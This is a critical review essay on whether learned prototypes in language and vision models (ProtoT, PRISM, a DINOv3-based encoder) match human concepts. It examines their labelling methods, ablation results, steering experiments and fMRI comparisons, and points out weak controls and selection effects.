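The angles between raw keys are an unreliable measure of how similar two prototypes are, because training leaves those angles partly arbitrary. Weights are also unreliable if the encoder gives nearly all the weight to one prototype, because "zebra" and "horse" are then never active together, just as "zebra" and "lorry" never are. With softmax, centred log weights avoid both problems. The logarithm of a weight is log a_i = s_i − log(exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_N)), and the last term is the same for every prototype, so subtracting the average log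 weight for each input leaves each score minus the average score. Reshaping the queries and keys doesn't change this difference, nor does adding one vector to every key. Two prototypes are similar by this measure if their values rise and fall together over many inputs.

### Hard cases

Suppose a "woman" prototype actually responds to long hair. The test set has 500 photographs of women, 450 with long hair, and 500 of men, 25 with long hair. The prototype has an F1 score of 0.92 for "woman", which most people would accept as good coverage, but the prototype is wrong on all 50 short-haired women and all 25 long-haired men. People also use hair as a cue, so relying on it isn't a mismatch in itself. But people can usually tell when the cue misleads them, so a test has to include enough such cases to show whether the prototype's response changes too.

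A concept may also be split across several prototypes. Suppose three prototypes respond to zebra faces, zebra bodies and distant herds, and each covers a different third of the zebra photographs with no false alarms. Each has an F1 score of only 0.5, but the sum of their weights detects zebras perfectly. The weights can be added because they are shares of one mixture, and the four claims can then apply to the group. However, a set of 1,000 prototypes contains about 166 million groups of three, and some will fit almost any concept by chance, so the group has to be chosen on one set of inputs and tested on another.

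In the opposite case, one prototype serves two concepts. A prototype that is active on the word "bank", whether the text is about money or rivers, matches a word rather than a concept. Its value vector is the same in both cases, so later layers must get the information that distinguishes the two meanings from other prototypes or from elsewhere in the network. But a prototype that is active on both zebras and barcodes might match a single concept, "black and white stripes". If piano keys and striped shirts also activate it, that name fits better than "zebras and barcodes".

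The last case is a regular pattern that has no name. *Through the Looking Glass: Directly Reading and Writing Transformers* (2026) reports that somewhat over a quarter of what drives a unit in a language model corresponds to categories of words in the vocabulary. The rest has no name in those terms, but grammatical categories appeared when the paper sorted it by the earlier components that supply it. A pattern can therefore be "unnamed" merely because no group of words in the vocabulary expresses it, and a linguist might well have a term for it. People also have concepts they have no words for, and make up others as needed, such as "things to sell at a garage sale".

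A practical test is to show people examples of a prototype and see whether they can sort new ones. If they can, the pattern is learnable, but they may not have had the concept before the test. Studies should report whether people can learn the pattern separately from whether they already had the concept.

### Colours, days and other continuous concepts

Many concepts have internal structure beyond whether they apply, which the claims so far leave out. Hues form a circle, for example, and so do the days of the week. For such concepts, whether any single prototype looks like a concept can depend on how many prototypes there are.

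Put the seven days at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, and use each day's position as the query. Take three directions 120 degrees apart, the first pointing at Monday. Let each prototype's key be one third of its direction and its value twice its direction. With sparsemax and τ = 1, this encoder rebuilds all seven days exactly. The first prototype's weights are:

| Day | Weight |
|---|---|
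| Monday | 0.67 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.54 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 0.26 |
| Thursday, Friday | 0.03 |

Someone who looked only at the prototype's top input would call it "Monday", but it responds almost as strongly to Sunday and Tuesday. An encoder with seven prototypes and a low temperature could instead place one prototype on each day, and its error would also be zero.

The internal vectors of real language models form similar shapes, which researchers call manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues varied one concept at a time in short texts and recorded the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors for the days of the week lay around a loop, and those for colours lay on a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the vectors along these manifolds, for example from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's word probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests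 that the model uses the manifolds.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer. Many partly redundant entries each covered a region of a manifold, and rebuilding the manifold took far more entries than its dimension requires, which they call dilution. In principle, an SAE could represent a circle with a few entries that are active together at every point. Among calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Inspecting a single entry would therefore show only a fragment of the concept. They could recover some of the groups of entries by looking at which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other, but the similarity of the entries' vectors was a poor guide.

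In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed the dictionary by arranging its entries in blocks. Each block's values form a vector, whose length indicates how strongly a concept is present and whose direction indicates which version of it. Two of the three variants of their block-sparse featurizer keep only the k blocks with the longest vectors. For a point on a circle at angle θ, a block of two entries could hold (cos θ, sin θ). Its length is 1 at every angle, so the block stays active all the way round, whereas a single ReLU entry with the value cos θ would switch off for half of the circle.

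On artificial data made by adding known shapes together, the featurizers recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, against 53% for a top-k SAE. This comparison favours the featurizers, because the data follow the assumption they are built on. The result for a method called MFA, which averages its components with weights that sum to 1, matters more for prototype encoders. MFA recovered only 38%, but adding the components instead of averaging them raised this to 88%. Fel and colleagues explain that weights that sum to 1 express uncertainty about which component is responsible, while the data contained several at once. By the same reasoning, equal weights on "zebra" and "lorry" might mean either uncertainty about which is present or that the picture shows both.

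Fel and colleagues also trained the featurizers on DINOv3, a vision model that learned from unlabeled images. Blocks of two to four entries described its activations most compactly. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used about three. In the older image classifier InceptionV1, where earlier researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different angles, a single block responded to curves at every angle.

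The lighting test comes closer than compactness or smooth geometry to showing that a block matches a human concept. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, then searched for blocks that varied with the light. One followed the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun, and another followed the cast shadows. Both did so for objects as different as a teapot and a cow, which is good evidence that they generalise across objects. However, Fel and colleagues chose the two blocks for their fit to these same renderings, so new scenes would be a stricter test. They also suspect that blocks would suit language or video less well.

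For a continuous concept, the four claims apply more naturally to a group of prototypes than to a single one. The similarity claim also becomes more specific, because neighbouring positions should correspond to things people judge to be alike.

### Why a match might be expected

One argument is that prototypes should match human concepts even though no one assigns their meanings. The reasoning is that a narrow bottleneck forces prototypes to specialise, specialised prototypes follow recurring patterns in the data, and human concepts refer to those patterns.

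Yordanov and colleagues explain why prototypes might specialise. Each of the 32 prototypes in a layer of their language model controls a channel. Softmax divides each earlier word among the channels, each channel keeps a running average of what it receives, and the model uses these averages when processing later words. Averaging several meanings in one channel blurs them, which creates pressure to separate them.

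Some evidence suggests that the bottleneck is real. When Yordanov and colleagues lengthened the text their small model could use from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word, rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while that of an ordinary transformer fell slightly. At the longer length, doubling the number of prototypes cut the perplexity to 76.1, while doubling the size of the model's internal vectors cut it to 70.2. The main constraint was apparently how much each prototype's channel could carry, rather than the number of prototypes.

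Averaging vectors can preserve the information in them. The average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), and a later layer can still detect that both were present. Each channel in the small model has 128 numbers, which is enough room to represent several meanings at once. The model can also bypass the prototypes, because skip connections carry each word's vector past them and a learned multiplier can reduce their output.

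Soft mixtures further weaken the pressure on individual prototypes to match concepts. *Prototypes of the Mind* (Chen, Ahn and Tsao, 2026) describes a vision encoder that represents each image patch as a mixture of 128 of its 1,000 prototypes, with softmax weights. The paper calls the scores behind these weights cosine similarities, although its formula shows a plain dot product. If they are cosine similarities, they lie between −1 and 1, so no prototype can make up more than about 5.5% of the mixture. The meaning of a patch may then lie in the combination, and no individual prototype has to represent much by itself.

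It is easier to defend the claim that specialised prototypes follow patterns in the data, because a vector that helps with many inputs lowers the loss more than one that helps with a few. Fel and colleagues recall a classic result from 1996, in which an algorithm given only natural images and a sparsity requirement learned small oriented edges, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. It is harder to say which patterns the prototypes will follow. "Red square" can recur just as "red" does, and long hair is correlated with women in most photograph collections. The number of prototypes also affects whether "zebra" gets one prototype, gets several, or shares one with other striped animals.

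Rosch and Mervis's findings support a link between learned prototypes and human concepts. If categories form around attributes that occur together, people and networks exposed to the same world should find some of the same groups. But people also group things by cause and purpose, as in the skunk and garage sale examples, and a network that sees only pixels may have little information about either. Human groupings also differ between cultures. The distinction between cutting and breaking seems obvious to English speakers, but it isn't universal. Networks can also learn prototypes that match no human concept, because training rewards any pattern that improves prediction, whether or not people have noticed it. The argument therefore makes some matches likely, especially for common, visible categories, but gives no reason to expect most prototypes to match.

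It also assumes that a network's concepts are parts that add up to its internal vectors, which may not be true. Suppose a network represents "large" as (1, 0), "furry" as (0, 1) and "bear" as (0.8, 0.6). A bear's vector is then either one "bear" or 0.8 "large" plus 0.6 "furry". Adding both descriptions gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the bear's vector. Yet later layers may use both descriptions, with one layer reading the "bear" direction to retrieve facts about bears and another reading "furry" to predict allergies. If there is a prototype for each animal, the allergy layer appears to have a separate connection to every furry animal, and if there is one for each attribute, the layer that stores facts about bears appears to have a separate connection to each of a bear's attributes. A dictionary with both kinds of prototype can divide the vector between them, but its weights no longer equal the quantities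 that the later layers read.

One reply is that the attributes are the real units, and "bear" is only a common combination of them. On this view, a network that had the concept could represent a tiny, hairless bear as a bear, which would require a separate direction for "bear". If it has one, "bear" and the attributes can both be in the dictionary without double counting. But the original problem remains where a network does rely on the combination, because the layer that reads it still needs explaining. A "bear" prototype could pass every test of coverage and generalisation while the later layers work mainly with directions that match no prototype. Testing the claim about use therefore requires examining what those layers read from z, as well as what the prototype adds to it.

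## What prototypes represent in language models

Two recent language models use learned prototypes, and their developers report that many of these prototypes match concepts people can name. But the prototypes have different functions in the two models. A "woman" prototype would control what one model stores about the words so far, while in the other it would represent places in a text where the next word is likely to be about women.

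### Prototypes as channels in ProtoT

In an ordinary transformer, attention lets each word collect information directly from every earlier word. ProtoT, the Prototype Transformer that Yordanov and colleagues built, uses its 32 prototype channels per layer instead, so information from earlier words can reach a later word only through them. For the word at position i, a layer takes three steps:

1. The write gate compares each earlier word's vector x_j with all 32 prototypes and applies softmax. This gives word j a weight a_jk for each channel k, and the word's weights sum to 1.
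2. Each channel averages what the earlier words have written to it. A word counts for more if it has a high weight and for less if it is far back, because the channel multiplies its weight by β_k, a learned number between 0 and 1, once for every position between it and the current word.
3. The read gate compares a transformed version of the current word with the same 32 prototypes, applies softmax again, and mixes the 32 averages in those proportions.

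If V is the matrix that turns a word's vector into what it writes, the content of channel k is

m_k = Σ β_k^(i−j) a_jk V x_j / Σ β_k^(i−j) a_jk

where both sums run over the earlier words only. Suppose β_k is 0.5 and three earlier words gave the channel weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, oldest first. The discounts are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the words make up 47%, 11% and 42% of the average. The oldest word still counts most because it matched the prototype best.

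A ProtoT prototype therefore supplies a key but no fixed value. The channel passes on a weighted average of the text, so its content differs for every text. Because the weighted sum is divided by the total weight, the average would be the same if every word's weight were a tenth as large. A "woman" channel thus holds a full-sized average even in an article about diesel engines, made from the words that match the prototype best, however poorly they match.

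Yordanov and colleagues expect the blurring from averaging to make channels specialise. They also found that a word's contribution to a channel tends to fade quickly. They convert β_k into a half-life, the number of tokens after which the contribution halves, and only a quarter of the prototypes had a half-life above 13.4 tokens. Prototypes with short half-lives responded somewhat more often to the same few words, such as "in" and "the", but the correlation was weak (−0.22).

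In the passages that activate a prototype most, the read weight tends to peak one token before the write weight. For example, in "type of fall protection systems", one channel's read weight peaked at "fall" and its write weight at "protection". This is consistent with next-word prediction, since the model has to predict "protection" when it is at "fall". The prototype seems to help the model predict a kind of word as well as store it.

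### How capable the model is

The small version of ProtoT has 6 layers and 192 prototypes, and the large version has 12 layers and 384 prototypes. Yordanov and colleagues trained the large version on about 94% of a 250-million-token collection of educational web text. They compared it with a standard LLaMA-style transformer and with Mamba and DeltaNet, whose computation, like ProtoT's, grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

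| Large model | Perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE score | Writing quality (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1042 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

GLUE is a set of English comprehension tasks. The Elo ratings come from a small language model that compared pairs of continuations the models wrote for 100 prompts. ProtoT's perplexity is 14% higher than the LLaMA-style model's, so replacing attention makes prediction worse, but ProtoT still works as a language model.

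However, all four models are very weak by current standards. On the prompt where ProtoT's continuation came closest to the original text, it repeated "the risk of prostate cancer is higher in men than in women" until it reached the length limit. A more capable model's prototypes might look quite different.

### How the prototypes got their names

To name the large model's prototypes, Yordanov and colleagues added up each prototype's write weights within each passage of a validation set and kept the ten passages with the highest totals. They gave these passages and the words with the most weight to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. They used it to name the main theme, count how many of the ten passages contained it, and count the unrelated themes. It also produced a "disentanglement" score from 1 to 10 for how clearly the main theme stood out.

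They applied the same procedure to the LLaMA-style model's attention heads, four per layer, and to entries from an SAE trained on each layer. Each SAE had 4,096 entries, from which they took either the 32 whose activity varied most or the 32 that were active most often. To set a floor for the scores, they also had GPT-5.1 score sets of ten random sentences.

| Source of the ten passages | Disentanglement | Passages with the main theme | Unrelated themes |
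|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
| SAE, most variable entries | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| SAE, most frequent entries | 5.52 | 7.47 | 4.68 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Random sentences | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

GPT-5.1 found a theme in four out of ten random sentences on average, so the effective minimum score is 3.2 rather than 1. ProtoT scores well above that, but only slightly above the SAE. Yordanov and colleagues argue that the comparison favours the SAE, because they scored every ProtoT prototype but only selected SAE entries. But the selection could easily have lowered the SAE's score, because entries that are active very often probably respond to something broad, and the most frequent entries did score lower than the most variable ones. A random sample of entries would have been a fairer test.

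The prompt also encouraged generous names. One of its worked examples gives lists of top words dominated by forms of "do" and "know", and tells GPT-5.1 that they can safely count as a single theme, "knowledge and questions". Some of the resulting names are precise, and others are very loose:

- A prototype in layer 9 responds to dates and periods, such as "during the late 19th and early 20th centuries". It scored 9, and all ten passages fit.
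- One in layer 1 got the name "descriptions of significant risks, problems, or stressors". GPT-5.1 counted nine matching passages out of ten, although they include one on the highs and lows of the 1960s and one on a ring that may have inspired Tolkien. It scored 6.
- One in layer 5 got the name "educational or expository texts", which describes most of the training data. It scored 4.

GPT-5.1 named each prototype from a set of passages, then scored the name on those same passages. Yordanov and colleagues did not test whether the names predict which new passages activate a prototype. They mention human evaluation but give no ratings from it.

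The random sentences are also a weak control. A randomly chosen direction in a trained network would pick out passages that resemble each other, because the network gives similar vectors to similar text. Those passages would probably score above 3.2. Without scores for random directions, the table doesn't show how much of the 6.52 comes from what the prototypes learned.

### What switching off a prototype changed

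Yordanov and colleagues tested whether the model uses its prototypes by switching off three of them, which they did by blocking writing to the prototype's channel. The first was a "female" prototype in layer 9, whose top passages contain words like "women" and "girls". The second was a "male" prototype in the same layer, and the third, a control, had no clear connection to gender. They used seven sentences that mention women and girls, and measured how the model's probability for "women" or "girls" changed. They left out cases where the original probability was below 1%, which left five cases for "women". The changes here are relative, so −50% means the probability halved.

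| Text just before "women" | Original probability | "Female" off | "Male" off | Control off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inequalities of | 3.21% | −16.6% | +17.0% | +2.3% |
| empowering | 4.24% | +1.4% | +7.1% | +0.4% |
| protect the rights of | 13.54% | −2.3% | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| equal opportunities for | 10.14% | +3.5% | +2.2% | +0.5% |
| climate change affects | 11.87% | −1.7% | −2.6% | −0.3% |

The headline 16.6% drop is a fall in probability from 3.21% to about 2.68%. It comes from the sentence in the first row, which Yordanov and colleagues chose because it activates the "female" prototype more than any other. A language model wrote the other sentences, where the probability rose twice and fell twice, and the average change was slightly positive. The effects are larger than the control's, so the prototype seems to affect predictions about women, but not in a consistent direction. For "girls",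 the probability fell by 10.7% in the chosen sentence and by about 1% on average in the other six.

Another result is harder to explain. When they blocked reads from the "female" channel instead of writes to it, the probability of "women" in the chosen sentence rose by 7.6%. They describe both operations as switching off the whole channel, but then the results should be the same, so at least one operation must be doing something else.

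Two more models were trained from different seeds to test whether the same concepts return. All three models had a "COVID" prototype, in layers 1, 7 and 6. This is encouraging, although the prototypes were identified by inspecting their top passages rather than by matching weights across the same inputs. Switching them off had little consistent effect on the probability of "COVID". The average changes were about +0.2%, −0.6% and −0.1%, and individual changes in the third model ranged from −22% to +27%.

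The paper's summary gives a mean of −4.52% for COVID, calculated by taking the most negative result among the models for each sentence and averaging these over the sentences. Choosing the lowest of several results makes the average negative even when the effects are random.

The clearest case is the "New Zealand" prototype. Replacing it with random numbers lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, by 20.7%, 12.4%, 1.1% and 3.5%. The test had no control prototype, so replacing another prototype in the same layer might have lowered it at least as much. For a "mental health" prototype, the largest drop in the probability of "mental" was 2.2%.

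Yordanov and colleagues call these edits "highly surgical" because perplexity on the test sentences usually changed by less than 1%. But an edit that barely changes the target word can't disrupt the rest of the sentence much. They also didn't measure perplexity on unrelated text. The "New Zealand" edit had the most consistent effect on its target, but it also raised perplexity by up to 3.5%.

### What 32 prototypes leave room for

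Small effects don't prove that the names are wrong. The nine layers before layer 9 have already moved information between words, and skip connections carry the results around layer 9's channels. The word "girls" earlier in the sentence can therefore make "women" more likely even if the "female" prototype contributes nothing.

In another experiment, Yordanov and colleagues roughly estimated how much the model's predictions depend on the prototype weights. They made small changes to sentences, such as adding a typo or swapping in a synonym, and measured how much the predictions shifted. They then reran each changed sentence with the prototype weights from the original. If the shift came mostly from the weights, this should have removed most of it. The largest reduction was about a fifth, for punctuation changes, and the reduction for synonyms was about 4%. However, the content in the channels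 still differed, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the channels from that of the skip connections.

The number of prototypes also limits what a prototype's name can mean. The model has only 384, far too few for each human concept to have its own. In each layer, the model divides each word's full weight among 32 prototypes, so the average prototype receives about 3% of the layer's total weight across all texts. If a "COVID" prototype received an average share, most of that weight would have to come from text unrelated to the pandemic. Its name is based on ten passages, while the validation set contains about 18,000 documents. The prototype may well respond to disease in general, or to several unrelated things, and merely reach its highest weights on COVID.

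In the first layer of a six-layer test model, the top prototype typically got only 7.9% of a word's weight, compared with 3.1% for an even split. The weights are more concentrated in later layers, so names probably describe those prototypes better. Yordanov and colleagues say that some prototypes remain polysemantic and that the labels are approximations.

### Prototypes as typical predictions in PRISM

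PRISM has far more prototypes, up to 16,384, and puts them after the last layer. *Prototype Language Models* introduces PRISM as a way to trace a model's predictions to its training data. Guide Labs develops PRISM, and three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company, including Julius Adebayo, its co-founder and chief executive. These three have a commercial interest in the prototypes being readable, so independent tests would be especially useful.

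At each position, PRISM computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and every prototype, then applies ReLU and top-k to get the weights a_i. The weighted sum of the prototypes, ĥ = Σ a_i p_i, approximates the hidden state. The model then adds back the residual, h − ĥ, which is whatever the prototypes missed. The output layer, a matrix W, then gives the word scores:

scores = W(h − ĥ) + Σ a_i W p_i

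Each prototype contributes a fixed list of word scores, W p_i, multiplied by the prototype's weight. The highest-scoring words for one prototype are "streams", "rivers", "ponds" and "lakes".

This makes every prediction a sum of readable parts, but the sum always equals Wh, the same result the model would compute without prototypes. If h is (2, 1) and the prototypes reconstruct it as (1.9, 0.8), the residual is (0.1, 0.2), and adding it back gives (2, 1) before W is applied. Any other set of vectors would also give a correct breakdown of the same prediction. Whether this one is informative depends on the size of the residual and what the prototypes mean.

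Training uses one loss to penalise the residual and two clustering losses to tie the prototypes to real text. The first clustering loss pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch, and the second pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. According to the formulas, the prototypes cancel out of the final scores, so the usual next-word loss affects the hidden states but does not directly affect the prototypes.

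The developers tested the clustering losses on a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, with 1,024 prototypes and 16 active at a time. Clustering raised the average prototype's cosine similarity with the nearest hidden state in real text from 0.18 to 0.99, while increasing the next-word loss by 0.6%. In a story about a birthday cake, the top prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it. As with the toy encoders for coloured shapes, models with similar losses can have very different prototypes.

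Removing the prototypes from the sum raised the loss by about 8.1 from a baseline of 1.25, and removing the residual raised it by 0.6. This shows that the prototypes account for most of the hidden state. The increases were almost the same for the model without clustering, 7.9 and 0.6, so they aren't evidence that the prototypes are meaningful.

Fitting prototypes to an already trained model worked less well than training the two together, with similarity to real hidden states reaching at most 0.47. Joint training changes the hidden states as well as the prototypes, so PRISM's prototypes partly describe a network that training has made easier to describe with prototypes.

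### Results at larger scale

The developers trained PRISM at four sizes and compared each with a GPT-style model that had the same layers and was trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks.

| Parameters | Perplexity, GPT-style | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, GPT-style | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
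| 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |

The gap nearly closes at the largest size, but that result comes from a later and stronger run with different settings. That run used 32 active prototypes out of 16,384, while the smaller models used 256 out of 8,192. A person could not read 256 prototypes for every word. On a second collection of text, the largest PRISM model had a perplexity of 17.90 after 10 billion tokens, compared with 15.50 for the GPT-style model. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach 15.26. Readable output therefore takes more training to reach similar perplexity, even though the prototypes add only 1.7% to the largest model's parameters.

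### How PRISM's prototypes get their labels

For each prototype, the developers collect the words with the highest scores in W p_i and the training passages where the prototype has its highest weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, uses these to write a short name and description, then assigns a category. Some examples from the 1.6-billion-parameter model are:

| Label | A passage that activates it | Top next words |
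|---|---|---|
| Psychological concepts | "…also aims to build a sense of" | purpose, belonging, ownership |
| Year numbers | "…until America entered World War II in" | 1945, 1941, 1944 |
| Place-name completion | "The Riverwalk in San" | Francisco, Diego, Antonio |
| Instruction verbs | "For more information, please" | visit, contact, see |

The developers picked examples like these because the passages and the top words visibly agree, so the table is little evidence of how often that happens. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), a post on the company's website, gives the share of all prototypes in each category. About 35% concern low-level word structure and 20% grammatical scaffolding. Medical and biological language makes up about 7%, and science and technology 5%. Even with 16,384 prototypes, more than half concern how text is put together rather than what it is about, which makes them unlike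 concepts such as "woman" or "zebra".

Agreement between the passages and the top words is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a passage's hidden state points in the same direction as a prototype, both give the same ranking of next words, because W is linear. The prototype's top words will then fit the passage whenever the model's prediction does. Agreement therefore mostly shows that the model predicts sensible words and that the prototype is close to real hidden states, which the clustering losses already encourage.

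Testing whether a label predicts the prototype's weight on new passages would be a better check. *Prototype Language Models* describes the labels more modestly, as "lightweight" summaries that help people navigate the set.

### Using the prototypes to change predictions

To reduce sexual content, the developers picked out the 86 of 16,384 prototypes whose top words matched a list of keywords. During generation, they subtracted five times these prototypes' contributions from the word scores. Another language model rated the texts for quality and for sexual or otherwise unsafe content. Over 50,000 pairs of texts, the average rating for unsafe content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while the rating for quality barely changed, from 1.010 to 1.003.

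This is a good result for controlling the model, but it is weaker evidence about what the prototypes represent. Subtracting a prototype's contribution once would remove it, so subtracting it five times pushes the model away from the words the prototype favors. Because the developers chose the prototypes by their top words, the edit lowers the scores of many words on the original list. Unlike a plain list of banned words, it does this only in contexts where the prototypes are active. Comparing the edit with lowering those words' scores directly would show how much this dependence on context matters.

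In another experiment, the researchers kept the 1.6-billion-parameter model fixed and learned small adjustments to its prototype contributions for four multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.3 for the same method with an SAE. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose by 6.4 points. On another, the SAE did slightly better. The SAE had also trained on only 10 million tokens, compared with 10 billion for the prototypes.

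One corrected answer was to a question about why an old-fashioned light bulb differs from an LED. The original model chose "white light". The adjustment weakened a prototype for colours and brightness and strengthened two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to the correct one, "heat". The prototypes' apparent meanings explain this correction, but the developers selected the example to illustrate the method.

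### What "represents" means in each model

*Prototype Language Models* notes that the two groups use the word "prototype" differently. It describes ProtoT's prototypes as communication channels and reserves "prototype" for vectors that stay close to real examples.

| | ProtoT | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prototypes are | In every layer | After the last layer |
| What a prototype supplies | A key | A key and a value |
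| What a high weight means | This word writes to, or reads from, the channel | The hidden state here resembles the prototype |
| What the prototype passes on | An average of earlier words, different for every text | The same list of word scores every time |

When Yordanov and colleagues say that a ProtoT prototype represents "woman", they mean that words about women get high weights for writing to its channel. The prototype selects what goes into the channel but contains no information about women itself. The most direct test of its use would be to switch off the channel and check whether the model loses information. For example, if a text introduces a woman and the next sentence needs a pronoun, "she" should become less likely. The published tests measure only the words "women" and "girls" in sentences that mention both.

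A PRISM prototype represents a kind of position in a text, such as the end of "The Riverwalk in San", where the model predicts one of several place names. Its contribution can be calculated before any experiment because W p_i is the same at every position. But the concept is tied to the next word, so a paragraph entirely about San Francisco may activate the place-name prototype only after "San".

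PRISM's prototypes also come with training passages, chosen because their hidden states resemble the prototype once training is over. These need not be the passages the model learned an answer from. Ley and Adebayo suggest that a medical answer might draw 60% from a prototype grounded in peer-reviewed abstracts, but removing those abstracts from the training data might not change the answer if thousands of other texts contain the same pattern. Testing this would require retraining the model without them, which PRISM's developers leave to future work.

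## What prototypes represent in vision models

Researchers mostly judge a vision model's prototypes by the pictures that activate them, because the model has no list of next words from which to infer what a prototype means. Chen and colleagues, whose encoder represents image patches as mixtures of prototypes, also use brain scans and edited images. The older SysBinder design was tested on computer-generated scenes where the colour and shape of every object are known, which allows a more exact check.

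### Learning prototypes by predicting the next patch

The encoder starts from the output of DINOv3, which divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid and describes each cell with 768 numbers. It then takes three steps:

1. It merges the grid into 8 × 8 patches and passes them through four attention layers. Reading row by row, each patch can collect information only from itself and earlier patches.
2. It scores each patch against the 1,000 prototypes, keeps the 128 highest scores, applies softmax and mixes the same prototypes in those proportions.
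3. A decoder uses the mixtures so far to predict DINOv3's description of the next patch. The loss is the squared error of this prediction.

The training images come from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and the training uses no labels.

Because the model is trained to predict what comes next, a "face" prototype could be active where a face is likely to come next as well as where there is one. ProtoT's read weights suggest something similar in text, where they tend to peak one word early. Each patch's vector also contains information from earlier patches, so the position of a high weight is only a rough guide to what caused it.

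### How the selection of images affects the names

To see what a prototype responds to, Chen and colleagues averaged its weight over the 64 patches of each image in the MSCOCO validation set and took the 50 images with the highest averages. They then clustered these images by their CLIP similarity and picked 20 that shared a visual theme. The sets look coherent, and the paper names prototypes for airplanes, buildings, faces, zebras, tennis and crowds.

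The averaging favours objects that fill the image. If a prototype has a weight of 0.05 on four patches showing a small zebra and zero elsewhere, its average is about 0.003. An image where the prototype has a weight of 0.01 on every patch ranks higher, although it doesn't respond strongly to any of them.

The clustering is a bigger problem because it can make a polysemantic prototype look like a pure one. Twenty matching images guarantee only that 40% of the top 50 match. If the top 50 were 20 zebras, 15 buses and 15 pizzas, the procedure could show only the zebras. CLIP also learned by matching images with text, so it tends to group pictures by things people mention in captions, and the filter therefore favours whichever part of the top 50 is easiest to name.

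Chen and colleagues describe the clustering as optional and show some prototypes with and without it. They report that it changes which images appear but not what the prototypes seem to mean. Those for frontal faces, sports scenes and text remain recognisable. This is reassuring about the prototypes shown, but they were chosen by taking the four with the most weight in predicting each of several brain regions. The study covers 12 regions, so this method selects at most 48 of the 1,000 prototypes. Those are probably unusually coherent, because the regions respond to faces, bodies, places or words. Chen and colleagues don't count how many of the top 50 images fit each prototype's name.

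It also compares the prototypes with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The top images for the PCA components had no coherent theme. The main text says that PCA went through the same procedure, but the appendix describes applying it to the raw DINOv3 features and showing the 20 highest-scoring images, with no mention of clustering. If that is what happened, the PCA comparison used neither the four trained attention layers nor the filter. A fairer control would replace the prototypes with random vectors and keep everything else the same.

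The comparison with an SAE is more relevant, since SAEs are also meant to produce readable features. Among the SAE features that best predicted one face region, some showed text and others showed faces, while the corresponding prototypes consistently showed close-up faces. This comparison also rests on a few sets of pictures.

### Predicting brain responses

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Chen and colleagues used recordings from eight people who had looked at natural photographs. For each photograph, their model combines the 64 patches' weights into one list of 1,000 numbers, α, and predicts the voxel responses as Wα + b, where W and b are learned.

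The paper scores predictions by their correlation with the real responses. With DINOv3, the average score over eight regions was 0.338 for the original features and 0.394 for the prototype weights. The prototype score is about 70% of the noise ceiling, the best score possible given the noise in the scans, and 88% of the score of a more complex model. Prototypes also raised the average for two other vision models, but made predictions worse for both in the retrosplenial cortex, a region that responds to places.

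The prototypes may not have caused the improvement, because the prototype version also has four extra attention layers, which let each patch use information from other patches. Fitting the same linear model to the vectors just before they reach the prototypes would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

The correlation is also weak evidence about what individual prototypes represent. W can undo any invertible linear change to α, just as a linear layer after an encoder can undo such a change to the values, so a thousand unreadable mixtures of the weights could predict brain activity equally well. In line with this, changing the number of prototypes or how many each patch uses shifted the correlation by only about 0.01.

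The entries of W are more informative, because they show which prototypes a region uses. The prototypes with the highest weights show frontal faces for the occipital face area, sports scenes for a body region, and scenes such as room interiors for a place region. A word region uses prototypes for clocks, stop signs and the fronts of buses, all of which have lettering.

Chen and colleagues tested how much these top prototypes explain by fitting new models for one person using only the highest-weighted ones. Four prototypes gave an average correlation of 0.214 over 12 regions, compared with 0.416 for all 1,000. They reached 69% of the full correlation in one face region but only 29% in the occipital place area, so a few pictures summarize what drives the prediction much better in that face region. Four random prototypes would have been a useful baseline, since many prototypes are probably correlated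 with each other.

Models fitted to different people often selected the same prototypes, especially for face and body regions, which shows that the people's brains responded similarly. Because every model used the same trained dictionary, this overlap doesn't show that the prototypes would reappear if the dictionary were retrained with a new random seed.

### What agreement with the brain adds

The strongest part of this evidence is that nobody looks at the prototypes' images until the fitted model has selected the prototypes by how well they predict a face region. If the prototypes were arbitrary, there would be little reason for those images to show faces. Agreement with the brain therefore supports the claim that the prototypes cover a few broad categories. It is much weaker evidence about whether they represent "zebra" or "tennis", because none of the 12 regions is known for responding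 to either.

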